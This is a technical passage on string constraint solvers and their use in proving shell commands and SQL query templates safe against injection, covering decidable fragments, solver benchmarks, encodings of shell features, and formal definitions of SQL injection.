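Theorists classify such problems by the memory an algorithm needs in the worst case. This memory grows polynomially with the formula's length for PSPACE problems, exponentially for EXPSPACE problems, and doubly exponentially for 2-EXPSPACE problems. Chen and colleagues explain in their work on position constraints that the decidable fragments automata-based solvers use range from PSPACE to 2-EXPSPACE, depending on which extra operations the formulas may contain. Deciding straight-line formulas with joining, transducers and replace-all takes exponential memory in the worst case if every operation has at most one result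 for each input.

Operations with several possible results can require far more computation than functions. For a function, the algorithm can propagate each condition backwards separately and combine them later. This fails if an operation may turn *x* into either `a` or `b`, because *x* can satisfy "the result is `a`" and "the result is `b`" separately but not together. The algorithm therefore has to combine the conditions first. Chen and colleagues prove that if formulas may use transducers with several possible results together with replace-all, no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the computation required. Escaping always gives one result, so a developer can model it as a function and avoid the extra computation.

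These are worst cases, and ordinary formulas are often much easier. When Chen and colleagues tested the original OSTRICH solver, it solved every problem in their test sets despite the exponential bound.

### Why most templates are straight-line

A program that fills in a template usually computes each text from texts it already has, so its formula needs little change to be straight-line. If the program assigns the same variable twice, as in `cmd = "wc "` followed by `cmd = cmd + x`, the developer gives each version its own name, such as `cmd1` and `cmd2`. If the program branches, each path becomes a separate formula.

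Parsing often produces formulas that are not straight-line. Suppose a tool trims the blanks from an input and then splits the result at a dot. The trimmed text has two equations, one that computes it from the input and one that describes it as two parts with a dot between them. The second equation breaks the straight-line form, but the formula still passes the removal test, which goes forwards through the trimming and then backwards through the split.

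Comparing two computed strings can cause more serious trouble. A tool might accept *x* only if escaping leaves it unchanged:

escape(*x*) = *x*

This has the form of the undecidable transducer example. Here the developer can avoid the equation, because single-quote escaping leaves a text unchanged exactly when it contains no single quote, which is a simple pattern condition. Other comparisons have no such replacement. A loop that adds an unknown number of file names can't be written as a straight-line formula either, because such a formula has a fixed number of variables. The loop needs a theory of string sequences.

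### How the solvers work

Most string solvers rely on splitting equations. If *x* ◦ *u* = *y* ◦ *v*, then either *x* equals *y*, or one of them is the beginning of the other. The solver tries each case, removes the part that both sides share, and continues with what is left. This can go on forever. Take:

*x* ◦ `a` = `b` ◦ *x*

Here *x* cannot be empty, so it begins with `b` and has the form `b` ◦ *x*′. Removing the shared `b` leaves *x*′ ◦ `a` = `b` ◦ *x*′, which is the original equation with *x*′ in place of *x*. Counting letters shows that the equation has no solution, since the left side always has one more `a` than the right. Much of the skill in building a solver is in combining splitting with shortcuts like this.

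cvc5 works mainly with derivation rules. It translates complicated functions into word equations only when it needs to. Z3 combines several techniques, including automata and derivatives of regular expressions. The derivative describes what may follow once the solver has read a given character, so after an `a`, the expression `ab*` leaves `b*`. Both solvers are strong in practice, but neither comes with a guarantee that it finishes on every straight-line or chain-free formula.

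Z3-Noodler adds an automata-based method to Z3. The method picks a word equation and narrows the regular languages of the variables on each side until the two sides describe the same set of strings. This replaces the equations with separate conditions on each variable and length conditions that an arithmetic solver can handle. The method is complete for chain-free formulas, except those with transducers or replace-all, which Z3-Noodler does not support.

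OSTRICH2 runs three engines in turn, each for a fixed share of the time limit. One propagates regular languages forwards and backwards through the equations. Another propagates them only backwards, using automata that also count lengths and positions. Such an automaton can represent "between 1 and 1,000 copies of `a`" with one state, while an ordinary automaton needs about 1,000. The last engine represents strings as lists of characters and is useful for finding solutions to formulas outside the decidable fragments.

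The propagation engine is in principle complete for both the straight-line and the chain-free fragments. However, it first tries the steps that take little computation, and Hague and colleagues acknowledge that this order can, in rare cases, make a proof fail. When no other step applies, the engine picks one string that satisfies all the conditions on a variable, tries it, and rules it out if it fails.

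### Results on standard problems

The earlier test in which OSTRICH2 left 95 of 2,000 problems unanswered also covered the other solvers. Hague and colleagues, who develop OSTRICH2, drew the problems at random from about 100,000 in the 2025 release of the SMT-LIB collection. Each solver had one minute per problem on a laptop. The times below count each unsolved problem as a full minute.

| Solver | Solved, of 2,000 | Answered `unsat` | Solved, of the 35 with replace-all | Total time |
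|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z3-Noodler | 1,945 | 744 | 0 | 1.0 hours |
| OSTRICH2 | 1,905 | 758 | 25 | 4.1 hours |
| cvc5 | 1,884 | 729 | 2 | 2.2 hours |
| Z3 | 1,825 | 728 | 2 | 3.4 hours |

Z3-Noodler performs best on the whole sample and is by far the fastest. For templates, the `unsat` and replace-all results probably matter more. A developer hopes for `unsat`, which OSTRICH2 returned most often, though by a small margin. OSTRICH2 has a large lead on problems that use replace-all, the operation needed for single-quote escaping. cvc5 accepts this operation but solved only 2 of the 35 problems that use it. Because this group is small and its problems do not describe shell commands, a developer should try more than one solver on the actual template.

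Small differences in such rankings mean little. On a similar sample from the 2024 release, Hague and colleagues found that Z3 solved slightly more problems than cvc5, 1,886 against 1,878. The winners of the annual SMT-COMP competition have also changed. OSTRICH won the track for pure string problems in 2023, and Z3-Noodler has since won string categories.

### Propagating in both directions

The engine that works forwards and backwards grew out of the propagation study by Hague and colleagues. They prove that propagation finds a contradiction in every unsatisfiable formula that passes the removal test, which covers both straight-line and chain-free formulas. To measure its effect, they added it to a basic version of OSTRICH that previously propagated only backwards. They used three test sets:

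| Test set | With new propagation | Basic OSTRICH | cvc5 | Z3 | Z3-Noodler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 SMT-LIB problems | 1,799 | 1,486 | 1,878 | 1,886 | 1,985 |
| 1,000 sets of dominoes | 901 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 genetic problems | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The result on dominoes is less impressive than it sounds, because a person can solve each problem at a glance. Hague and colleagues describe sets of three dominoes on which every word has three characters, so the top and bottom texts of a row can agree only if the first domino has the same word on both halves. The other solvers' failures still show how little those solvers reason about replace-all.

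In the genetic problems, the solver must find an RNA string that four successive replacements turn into a given DNA string, much as a tool might escape a value in several steps. These problems are straight-line, so basic OSTRICH could already solve them all. It took about 43 minutes and the new version took 92, so the additional propagation is not always worth the time.

The new method also solved a formula that no other tested solver could. The formula describes a function that trims a decimal number, splits it at the point and removes unnecessary zeros, and the solver had to prove that the result always has the right format. Checking a tool that cleans up an agent's input before inserting it in a command would lead to similar formulas.

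Propagation has a provable limit outside its fragment. Let *x* be one or more `a`s, let *y* contain exactly one `b` and otherwise only `a`s, and consider:

*x* ◦ *y* ◦ *x* ◦ *y* = *y* ◦ *x* ◦ *y* ◦ *x*

The left side begins with more `a`s than the right, so the two can never be equal. Hague and colleagues prove that propagation cannot establish this, even when combined with equation splitting and case distinctions on regular languages, because the languages for *x* and *y* remain infinite in at least one branch and the method never compares the number of `a`s. An argument about lengths solves the problem easily, which is a good reason to run several kinds of solver side by side. On the SMT-LIB sample, cvc5 alone left 122 problems unsolved, and cvc5 together with the new method left 61.

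### Inequality and negated containment

Some policies require two unknown strings to differ. A copying tool, for instance, might have to check that the source and target file names differ, or that the target path does not begin with a protected directory that the user chose. Automata-based solvers formerly translated such conditions into further word equations, which take a lot of computation to solve.

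Chen and colleagues avoid this in a new version of Z3-Noodler. If two strings of equal length differ, they have different characters at some position, so the solver only has to find a mismatch with the same number of characters before it on both sides. It expresses these counts as arithmetic on how often each automaton takes each of its transitions. Once the solver has dealt with any word equations, it can decide a single inequality in polynomial time. Deciding several together is NP-complete, which is still hard in theory but requires far less memory than the old approach, whose memory use was doubly exponential.

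The researchers tested the method on 150,287 formulas, with a two-minute limit for each. All but 550 came from the symbolic execution of three Python projects, one of them a tool that corrects mistyped shell commands. The researchers wrote the other 550 as difficult cases.

| Solver | Unsolved, of 149,737 from programs | Unsolved, of 550 written by hand | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z3-Noodler, new version | 210 | 0 | 9 hours |
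| Z3-Noodler, old version | 1,028 | 480 | 53 hours |
| cvc5 | 69 | 550 | 26 hours |
| Z3 | 1,596 | 550 | 81 hours |
| OSTRICH | 8,357 | 550 | 811 hours |

The new version is clearly better than the old one. Its lead over cvc5 comes entirely from the handwritten formulas, since cvc5 left fewer of the program formulas unsolved. Each solver solved some formulas that the other didn't, and together they solved all but 10.

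Negated containment is harder. A policy might say that a command must not contain a certain secret, where both the command and the secret have unknown parts. To say that *h* contains *n*, a word equation is enough:

*h* = *p* ◦ *n* ◦ *s*, for some *p* and *s*

The negation means that the equation fails for every *p* and *s*, and formulas that mix "some" and "every" over word equations are undecidable in general. Chen and colleagues' method covers only flat languages, in which a string consists of a fixed number of parts and each part repeats one word. The language `(ab)*c(ab)*` is flat. The method fails on the set of all strings of `a`s and `b`s, which is not flat, because transition counts no longer determine the string. For example, `aabb` and `bbaa` have the same counts.

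*Negated String Containment is Decidable (Technical Report)* (Havlena, Hečko et al., 2025) proves that an algorithm can decide constraints of the form "*h* does not contain *n*" for all regular languages, which had long been an open question. The proof reduces the general problem to the flat one. If a variable occurs only in *n* and can be arbitrarily long, the solver can make *n* longer than *h*, so *h* cannot contain it. If a variable with a non-flat language occurs in both *n* and *h*, the proof replaces it with a single new character, because such a language always has values too irregular to match anything but themselves. If a variable with a non-flat language occurs only in *h*, the proof tries its short values one by one and otherwise restricts it to a flat part of its language. The problem remains decidable when combined with chain-free equations. The proof does not establish whether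 a solver can decide it quickly enough for practical use.

### Trusting the answer "unsat"

Hague and colleagues prove that their propagation rules never derive a false contradiction, but the proof does not cover their implementation. A programming error in the automata code could still produce a false contradiction and make the solver wrongly return `unsat`.

Solver developers search for errors with programs such as StringFuzz, which generates test formulas for string solvers. A developer can also run two solvers and rely on `unsat` only if both return it. This helps most if the solvers have little code in common. cvc5 and OSTRICH2 would be a better pair than Z3 and Z3-Noodler, because Z3-Noodler is built on Z3 and uses its arithmetic solver. If the formula describes the shell incorrectly, comparing solvers cannot reveal the mistake, because both are given the same formula.

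A certified solver also includes a machine-checked proof about its own code. CertiStr, an earlier project, verified automata whose transitions carry sets of characters, and used them to propagate regular languages forwards through joined strings. Kan extended it to transducers. The proof has two layers. The upper layer treats the label on each transition as an abstract set of characters and shows that the main operation is correct. The lower layer shows that an efficient version, with ranges such as `a` to `z` and fast data structures, does the same thing. Someone who needs a different kind of label only has to prove a new lower layer.

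This framework can express single-quote escaping. Each transition writes at most one character, but a transition can write without reading anything. The transducer can read a single quote and write the first character of `'\''`, then write the other three in three more transitions. Forward propagation is enough for a template that uses its value only once, but a template that uses a value twice, like the earlier `cp` template, needs the backward method.

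### Amazon's access policies

The best-known industrial use of string solvers is at Amazon Web Services, which analyses its customers' access policies with them. Hague and colleagues count this among the field's successes and cite a 2022 paper by Rungta, *A billion SMT queries a day*. The title indicates the scale, but some of those queries may not involve strings, because SMT solvers also handle numbers and other data.

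An access policy states who may do what with which resource, and it can describe resources with wildcards. Suppose an old policy gives access to everything that matches `reports/*`, and an administrator accidentally writes `reports*` in the new one. A solver can compare them with one formula:

*r* matches the new pattern ∧ *r* does not match the old pattern

The solver could return `reports-private` as a resource that only the new policy exposes. If it returned `unsat`, the new policy would expose no resource that the old one didn't. Like a template proof, an `unsat` answer covers infinitely many values.

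Amazon's access policies are much easier to describe precisely than shell commands. Amazon defines the policy language and runs the software that enforces it, so its engineers can make the formula and the enforcement agree. A wildcard in a policy applies directly to the name of the requested resource, and the policy can only grant or deny access. The effect of a shell command like Ana's also depends on variables, the files on disk and the program that the shell starts.

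## Which shell features string constraints can express

To prove something about a shell command, a developer has to translate every shell feature in it into operations that a solver supports. The published decidability results concern string operations in general, and most of their examples are JavaScript programs, so the developer has to infer from the POSIX standard which operation each shell feature corresponds to.

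Some shell features have no exact translation into string constraints, but a formula can cover every value the shell can produce, plus some it cannot. If the solver returns `unsat` for this larger set, no value the shell can produce will break the command. A `sat` answer may be a false alarm. Leaving out possible values is more dangerous, because one of them could break the command even though the solver returned `unsat`.

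### Quoting and plain variables

In the earlier `grep` template, the tool inserted *x* into the command string before the shell parsed it, so a quote mark in *x* could change the command's structure. With a shell variable, the shell parses `wc "$x"` before filling in the value, so a semicolon or quote mark in the value is an ordinary character. The formula can therefore describe the argument vector directly, without tracking quoting.

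A parser reads the quotes in the fixed text and removes them, which turns `"$dir/a.txt"` into *dir* ◦ `/a.txt`. The result is a single argument because double quotes preserve every character of an expansion's result. The Open Group makes an exception for `"$@"`, which produces one argument for each argument of the script, so it needs a list.

A plain variable becomes an unknown string, or a known one if the command has already assigned it a known value. A shell value can contain any byte except the null byte, while SMT-LIB strings consist of Unicode characters, so the formula should represent bytes as characters 1 to 255. The formula also needs a Boolean for whether the variable is set, because a string alone cannot distinguish an empty variable from an unset one.

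### Default values

The expansion `${x:-word}` gives the value of `x`, or `word` if `x` is unset or empty. The formula splits into two cases:

- *x* is not empty, and the result is *x*
- *x* is empty, and the result is `word`

Each case is straight-line if the rest of the command is. Related forms need small changes. `${x:=word}` also stores the default in `x`, so later assignments refer to a new version of the variable. If `x` is unset or empty, `${x:?word}` ends a non-interactive shell, so no later command runs. A command with *n* such expansions can have 2ⁿ cases.

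The default value in a parameter expansion can contain a command. In an example from The Open Group, `${x:-$(ls)}`, the shell runs `ls` only if `x` is unset or empty. A checker that looks for unlisted programs has to examine that case even if `x` normally has a value.

### Removing a prefix or suffix

The expansion `${x%/*}` removes the shortest suffix that matches the pattern `/*`, so `/home/ana/notes/a.txt` becomes `/home/ana/notes`. The `%%` operator removes the longest matching suffix. The `#` and `##` operators remove the shortest and longest matching prefixes.

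A transducer can represent suffix removal exactly if the pattern is constant. For `${x%/*}`, it copies characters until it guesses that it has reached the last slash, then writes nothing more and accepts only if no other slash follows. Wrong guesses never lead to acceptance, so each input has one output. If *x* contains no slash, the transducer copies all of it.

A path without a slash caused the Steam accident. As Lazarek and colleagues explain, the updater used this expansion on its own path to find its directory. When a user started it from inside that directory, the path was just `update.sh`, so the expansion returned the file name unchanged. The script then failed to enter a directory of that name, and the variable stayed empty.

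More complicated patterns also fit. Chen, Flores-Lamas and colleagues (2022), in *Solving String Constraints with Regex-Dependent Functions through Transducers with Priorities and Variables*, model JavaScript's regular expressions, in which a greedy operator takes as much text as possible and a lazy one as little as possible. They prove that the pre-image of a regular language under their extraction and replacement functions is again regular, and that their method decides all straight-line formulas with these functions. For a shell pattern *P*, the correspondence is:

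- `${x%P}` is the text that a greedy `(.*)` captures when all of *x* matches `(.*)P`
- `${x%%P}` is the text that a lazy `(.*?)` captures when all of *x* matches `(.*?)P`

Here the dot stands for any character, including a newline, and *P* has to be rewritten as a regular expression. If *x* has no matching suffix, the result is *x*.

Chen and colleagues tested their solver on JavaScript programs that they generated from 98,117 real-world regular expressions. It solved every query for 97% of the programs that extract text and 91.5% of those that replace text. Shell patterns should be easier to solve because the standard ones contain only wildcards and character sets.

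The method fails when the pattern is unknown. The result of `${x%"$y"}` is empty whenever *x* and *y* are equal, and if *x* is non-empty, only then. As with the assertion *x* = *y* in the previous section, no finite list of separate conditions on *x* and *y* describes this relation. The formula can safely treat the result as an arbitrary string, but it then loses the connection between the result and *x*.

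### When one argument becomes two

Field splitting can invalidate a proof because it changes the number of arguments. Suppose a clean-up script contains this command:

`rm -r $d/usr`

The command is meant to delete the directory `usr` inside a backup directory *d*, and the policy protects the system's own `/usr`. Lazarek and colleagues discuss this kind of command and report that the iTunes updater that wiped users' drives in 2001 contained similar code.

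A developer who forgets field splitting might write:

```
a := d ◦ "/usr"
assert a = "/usr"
```

The only solution is an empty *d*. If the developer adds the condition that *d* is not empty, the solver returns `unsat`, which seems to prove the command safe.

But the variable is unquoted, so the shell splits its value. If *d* is `old` followed by a blank, `rm` receives `old` and `/usr` as separate arguments. To represent this, the formula needs a separator that cannot occur in any shell value, written † here. The null byte is suitable. Let `split` be a transducer that replaces each run of blanks, tabs and newlines with one †:

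```
t := split(d)
a := "†" ◦ t ◦ "/usr†"
assert a contains "†/usr†"
```

The text between two separators is now one argument.

| Value of *d* | Text *a* | Arguments after `-r` |
|---|---|---|
| `old` | `†old/usr†` | `old/usr` |
| `my old` | `†my†old/usr†` | `my`, `old/usr` |
| `old` and a blank | `†old†/usr†` | `old`, `/usr` |
| empty | `†/usr†` | `/usr` |

The new formula is still straight-line, and its assertion describes a regular language. Working backwards through the three lines gives all the values of *d* for which `/usr` becomes an argument:

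- *d* is empty
- *d* ends in a blank, tab or newline
- *d* contains `/usr` as a complete word, followed by a blank, tab or newline

The condition that *d* is not empty removes only the first of these cases. Writing `"$d/usr"` removes the other two, because the shell does not split quoted text. Writing `"${d:?}/usr"` removes all three, because the text is quoted and a non-interactive shell stops if *d* is empty.

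The formula applies `split` only to *d*, so a quoted blank in a template's fixed text stays an ordinary character.

### The decision procedure for string sequences

The central idea of Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Procedure for A Theory of String Sequences*, is to store a list in a single string. Their formulas can express splitting a string into a list, joining a list into a string, filtering a list by a pattern, counting its elements, and reading or replacing the element at a given position. Satisfiability is undecidable for these formulas in general, but they prove it decidable for straight-line ones.

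The procedure encodes the list (*u*₁, …, *u*ₘ) as:

†*u*₁†*u*₂† … †*u*ₘ†

Splitting, joining and filtering then become transducers. Reading an element requires counting, so the procedure uses automata with counters that transitions can change but never test. To require that element *i* matches a pattern, the automaton skips text while counting separators, starts checking the pattern at some separator, and stops at the next one. An arithmetic condition then ensures that the count agrees with *i*.

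After the procedure has removed all assignments, only conditions on such automata and linear arithmetic remain. Deciding these is a PSPACE-complete problem.

This lets a checker set conditions on individual arguments of a shell command. It can require that the first word of `$cmd notes.txt` is a listed program, or that `$d/usr` produces exactly one argument. It can also permit intentional splitting, as with Ana's unquoted `$FLAGS`, which adds only counting options if every element of its list is `-l`, `-w` or `-c`.

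Hu and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on a JavaScript function that cleans up version numbers, turning `12a56b23` into `12.5623`. They checked whether the output could have the wrong format when the input has several parts. Their solver, OSTRICH-SEQ, returned a result in less than a second. cvc5 had returned none after 20 hours, and Z3 does not support one of the operations in the translated formula.

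OSTRICH-SEQ also solved all 48 test problems that use splitting, joining or filtering and could be translated for other solvers. Of these, cvc5 solved 40, the original OSTRICH 38, Z3 10 and Z3-Noodler 8. The problems came from JavaScript programs and OSTRICH-SEQ's own unit tests, so they give little indication of its speed on shell commands.

The shell also splits text slightly differently from Hu and colleagues, who keep the empty text before a leading separator as an element. According to the GNU Bash manual, the shell removes empty arguments that come from unquoted variables but keeps explicit ones such as `""`. A filter can delete the empty elements if the formula marks the explicit ones with another special character.

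The separators come from the variable `IFS`. A POSIX shell resets it to the default when it starts, so a checker can treat it as constant unless the command changes it. With an unusual separator, a formula that follows the 2024 standard literally could be wrong. A contributor to the Austin Group's issue tracker points out that in one Chinese character encoding, the second byte of `é` is the same as the byte for `m`. With `m` as the separator, the standard would require the shell to cut `é` in half, but the contributor knows of no shell that does this except those without support for multi-byte characters.

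### Wildcards

The result of `notes/*.txt` depends on which files exist. A formula can cover every possible directory by representing the result as a list of unknown length whose elements all match the pattern. If *L* is the set of matching paths, the encoded list has the form †(*L*†)⁺, meaning one or more elements from *L*. By default, the shell leaves a pattern unchanged if no file matches, so *L* should also include the pattern's own text.

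This encoding loses the actual file names and their order. It may cause a false alarm about a file that does not exist, such as one whose name begins with a hyphen and looks like an option. A checker could read the directory to get the exact list, but another process might add a file before the command runs.

An unquoted variable can also contain a wildcard such as `*`, which the shell can expand into any number of file names. The `rm` formula above is therefore complete only for values without wildcard characters. For other values, the formula has to allow an arbitrary list of file names, or the developer has to quote the variable.

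### Loops

Symbolic execution usually unrolls a loop by writing out its body a fixed number of times. Each copy can be straight-line code, but if the formula contains three rounds, an `unsat` result does not cover a fourth. A gate can rely on that result only if the loop is known to stop within three rounds.

Some loops don't need unrolling. If a loop runs `wc "$f"` for each file in a list, and no iteration affects another, the developer can prove the property for one arbitrary element. If a loop only collects names in a variable, the join operation can represent all its iterations at once. A loop whose condition depends on earlier results generally fits neither form.

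### Arithmetic

In `$((n+1))`, the shell reads the value of `n` as a number and writes the result as text. A transducer can do this exactly for a non-negative decimal number without leading zeros. It copies the leading digits, guesses where the trailing nines begin, adds one to the digit before them, and replaces each nine with a zero, so `1299` becomes `1300`. If the number contains only nines, the transducer writes a `1` followed by a zero for each nine.

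Adding two unknown numbers does not fit the pre-image method, for the same reason that deleting one unknown text from another does not. If the sum must be a `1` followed by zeros, the numbers could both be 5, both be 50, and so on, but they could not be 5 and 50.

String constraints cannot express the expansion `${#x}`, which gives the length of a value in decimal, for the same reason they cannot express the conversion from unary to binary notation. But if a command only compares the length with a number, the formula can use the length directly, without converting it to decimal.

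Hu and colleagues cite a separate decision procedure for formulas that convert between strings and integers, but it requires flat pattern conditions. A checker can more simply treat the result of an arithmetic expansion as any sequence of digits with an optional minus sign. Lazarek and colleagues similarly treat the result as an unknown value that forms one argument. In bash, a checker should also confirm that every untrusted value in the expansion contains only digits, because bash evaluates a variable's value there as another expression.

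### Command substitution

In `wc "$(cat list)"`, the argument to `wc` is the output of `cat` with trailing newlines removed. A formula can represent this output as an arbitrary string, which covers everything `cat` might print. The checker still has to examine the inner command separately, because the formula does not show that running `cat` is safe.

If an arbitrary string appears in an important position, the solver will often return `sat`. A developer can narrow the set of possible outputs by describing the inner program. For example, `date +%F` prints a date in digits and hyphens, and a transducer can represent how `basename` removes the directories from a path. The proof then also depends on the shell starting the expected program.

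### Nested text and `eval`

Substitutions can contain quotes and further substitutions. If the developer wrote all of this text, a parser can turn each level of nesting into another assignment in the formula. Nesting becomes a problem when a tool inserts unknown text before parsing, because that text could open new levels. As the first section explained, no finite automaton can match opening and closing marks at unlimited depth.

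A checker can set a limit on nesting depth and forbid anything deeper. The automaton must then track the context of every open level. Even with only two contexts, inside and outside double quotes, ten levels give 1,024 combinations. A limit of two or three levels is more practical and probably enough for most commands that agents write.

The command `eval` joins its arguments with blanks and parses the result as a new command. In `eval "wc '$x'"`, the shell first inserts the value of `x`, then parses the resulting text. A single quote in *x* can therefore end the quoted part, as in the `grep` template, and the same automaton and escaping function apply. The same is true when a command passes text to a second shell.

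If the agent runs `eval "$x"` and the value of `x` is unknown, that value can be any shell program. A string constraint can test whether the text contains certain characters, but it cannot establish what an arbitrary program will do. The checker should deny or escalate such a command unless it can determine the value and parse it.

### From arguments to effects

Even an exact argument vector does not show what a program does with its arguments. The arguments `-o` and `a.txt` make `sort` write its output to `a.txt`, replacing the old contents. The same arguments make `grep` search its input for the pattern `a.txt` and print the matching text. Because the strings are identical in both cases, someone has to give the solver a description of each program.

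A related problem is that different strings can name the same file or directory. In the clean-up example, if *d* is a single slash, the argument is `//usr`, which on Linux names the same directory as `/usr`. The formula can forbid this spelling and others such as `/./usr` with a regular expression. However, it cannot determine whether `old/usr` is a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another path), or whether `rm` will follow it, without a model of the file system and of `rm`.

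The table gives an encoding and a safe reaction for each feature. The shell analysis by Lazarek and colleagues uses similar encodings for default values, wildcards, arithmetic, command substitution and unrolled loops, and it handles `eval` only when its text is known. The other encodings are inferences from the POSIX rules and the solver results.

| Feature | Encoding | What is lost | Safe reaction |
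|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted text and variables | joined strings | nothing, if the formula records unset variables | rely on `unsat` |
| Default values | one case for each outcome | nothing | check every case |
| Prefix or suffix removal, constant pattern | transducer | nothing | rely on `unsat` |
| Prefix or suffix removal, unknown pattern | arbitrary string | the connection to the original value | escalate on `sat` |
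| Field splitting | list of strings | nothing, if `IFS` is known and the value has no wildcards | check every argument or require quotes |
| Wildcards | list of arbitrary matching names | which files exist, and their order | escalate if any possible name is harmful |
| Arithmetic | transducer for adding a constant, otherwise any number | the exact result of other calculations | require digits as input, and escalate on `sat` |
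| Command substitution | arbitrary string, or a model of the inner program | the actual output | check the inner command too |
| Nesting in unknown text | automaton with a depth limit | deeper levels | deny deeper nesting |
| Loops | fixed number of rounds, or a list operation | any later rounds | escalate if more rounds are possible |
| `eval` with a fixed frame | template with the quoting automaton | constructs that the automaton leaves out | escape the value and forbid those constructs |
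| `eval` on unknown text | none | the whole command | deny or escalate |

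## Checking SQL queries

SQL queries are easier to check than shell commands because a database does not rewrite a query's words before running it. The database uses a single parser, whose grammar the vendor usually publishes, and the files in the current directory don't affect how it parses the query. It also enforces its own permissions on who may read or change each table, regardless of the checker's result.

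Databases use different dialects of SQL, so a checker with the wrong parser can misread a query. In PostgreSQL, for example, `"salary"` in double quotes names a column, while MySQL by default treats it as text. A checker that parses a PostgreSQL query by MySQL's rules would overlook the column. Checking is also harder when queries call functions with side effects, or when policies depend on the stored data rather than on the query.

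### Input that fills one subtree

Suppose that Ana and her colleagues keep their notes in a shared database, where Ana is user 7. Her agent has a tool that lists the titles of her notes from one year, and the agent supplies only the year *x*:

`SELECT title FROM notes WHERE owner = 7 AND year = x`

In 2006, Su and Wassermann, in *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition of an attack on such a template. An input is harmless if it fills exactly one subtree of the query's syntax tree and the developer permits input of that kind. More precisely, let *u* be the text that the input contributes to the query, and let *U* be the set of permitted kinds of node, such as numbers. The query is an injection attack if it has a valid syntax tree and:

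no node of a kind in *U* covers exactly the text *u*

Queries without a valid tree do not count as attacks, because the database would reject them.

If *x* is `2024`, the condition has this tree, with brackets around the input:

```
AND
├─ owner = 7
└─ year = [2024]
```

One node, the number, covers the input and nothing else, so the input is harmless. Now let *x* be `2024 OR year = 2023`. In SQL, `AND` binds more tightly than `OR`, so the tree becomes:

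```
OR
├─ AND
│  ├─ owner = 7
│  └─ year = [2024
└─ year = 2023]
```

The input begins inside the left branch and ends in the right one. The smallest subtree containing all of it is the whole condition, which also contains the developer's `owner = 7`. No node covers the input alone, so the query is an attack, and it would return everybody's notes from 2023.

Escaping quotes would not have helped, because the input contains none. Su and Wassermann illustrate the same mistake with a web shop that escapes quotes in two inputs, even though one input is a number that the query does not put in quotes.

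The SQLCheck checker has to identify which parts of a finished query came from outside the program. The program therefore puts a secret marker before and after each input, and the markers stay with the input while it builds the query. SQLCheck parses the result with an extended grammar, which allows a pair of markers only around a complete parse-tree node of a permitted kind. If the query parses, SQLCheck removes the markers and passes it on; otherwise, it blocks the query. Su and Wassermann prove that this procedure allows exactly the valid queries that are not attacks under their definition.

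In tests on five web applications, each written in two programming languages, SQLCheck blocked all of about 18,400 attacks and allowed all of about 3,800 legitimate requests in each language, taking roughly 3 milliseconds per query. The proof already implies a perfect score, so the tests mainly show that the program contains no gross errors. Another research group had compiled the attacks from security advisories and similar sources, so none were designed specifically to defeat SQLCheck.

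An input can also fill one subtree and still change what the query means. In a template that ends in `owner = x`, the input `owner` produces the condition `owner = owner`, which is true for every row that has an owner. The policy in the SQLCheck test permitted column names, so it would have accepted this input. Ray and Ligatti, in *Defining Code-injection Attacks*, argue that the conventional definitions miss some attacks and flag some harmless inputs. Their definition depends on whether the application uses the input only as values, which need no further evaluation. A number is a value in this sense, but a column name is not, because the database has to look it up.

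### Describing every query a program can build

SQLCheck examines queries one at a time while the application runs. A year later, Wassermann and Su, in *Sound and Precise Analysis of Web Applications for Injection Vulnerabilities*, looked for the same attacks in the application's source code, before anyone used it. Their analysis describes all the queries that a program can build by a context-free grammar, a set of rules that each replace one symbol by a sequence of symbols and characters. Ana's tool would give:

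```
query → "SELECT title FROM notes WHERE owner = 7 AND year = " input
input → any string that the program lets through
```

The analysis derives these rules from the program. Each assignment becomes a rule, a branch adds alternatives, and a loop becomes a rule that refers to itself. Transducers represent functions such as escaping. If the program tests an input against a regular expression, the analysis keeps only the strings that pass. It labels input "direct" if a user supplies it and "indirect" if it comes from a source such as the database, where a user may have planted it earlier.

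The analysis found a bug in a news program that was meant to accept only numbers as user identifiers. The program's regular expression checked only that the input contained a digit, so it also accepted input with other characters. The resulting grammar showed that the input is placed between quotes in the query and can itself contain a quote, so a user could end the quoted text and add SQL.

Wassermann and Su ran the analysis on five PHP applications. It produced 24 reports about direct input. Nineteen were real vulnerabilities, 14 of them in the news program, and 5 were false alarms, a false alarm rate of 20.8%. It also produced 17 reports about indirect input, which are harder to judge because the danger depends on what the database can contain. It reported nothing for one content management system of 23,000 lines.

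Two of the false alarms arose because the analysis did not track PHP's silent conversion of text to true or false. The other three came from a handwritten escaping routine that worked with numeric character codes.

The researchers prove that if the analysis reports nothing, the program has no injection vulnerability as they define it. They had to rewrite some PHP code that their tool could not process, and checked by hand that the changes hid no errors. The largest application, with about 133,000 lines, took more than four hours to analyze.

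### Grammars, automata and a limit on length

Most of the steps in this analysis compare a context-free language with a regular one. For example, the analysis asks whether any possible input has an odd number of unescaped quotes. An algorithm can always answer such a question. It makes a copy *A*ᵢⱼ of each grammar symbol *A* for every pair of automaton states. The copy produces exactly those strings of *A* that take the automaton from state *i* to state *j*. A rule *A* → *B C* then becomes, for all states *i*, *j* and *k*:

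*A*ᵢₖ → *B*ᵢⱼ *C*ⱼₖ

The algorithm marks every copy that can produce a finished string. It first marks the copies that produce single characters or the empty string, then repeatedly marks any copy with a rule that contains only marked symbols, until nothing changes. This process ends because there are finitely many copies. The languages overlap if and only if the algorithm has marked a copy of the grammar's start symbol that leads from the automaton's start state to an accepting state.

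The same method decides whether a regular language contains every string in a context-free language, because the strings outside a regular language also form a regular language.

For inputs that are neither quoted text nor numbers, the analysis must check whether a permitted symbol of the SQL grammar can produce every possible input. This means deciding whether one context-free language is contained in another, which no algorithm can do for all grammars. The proof again uses Post's domino problem, which an algorithm for containment would solve. One grammar can produce, for every row of dominoes, the text along the top followed by the list of dominoes in reverse order. Another can produce every string that is not a row's bottom text followed by its reversed list. The first language is contained in the second exactly when no row has the same text along the top and the bottom.

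Wassermann and Su instead check a stricter condition than inclusion. They try to match each symbol of the program's grammar with a symbol of the SQL grammar so that every rule remains valid. If they find such a match, inclusion holds; otherwise, they report a vulnerability, which may be a false alarm.

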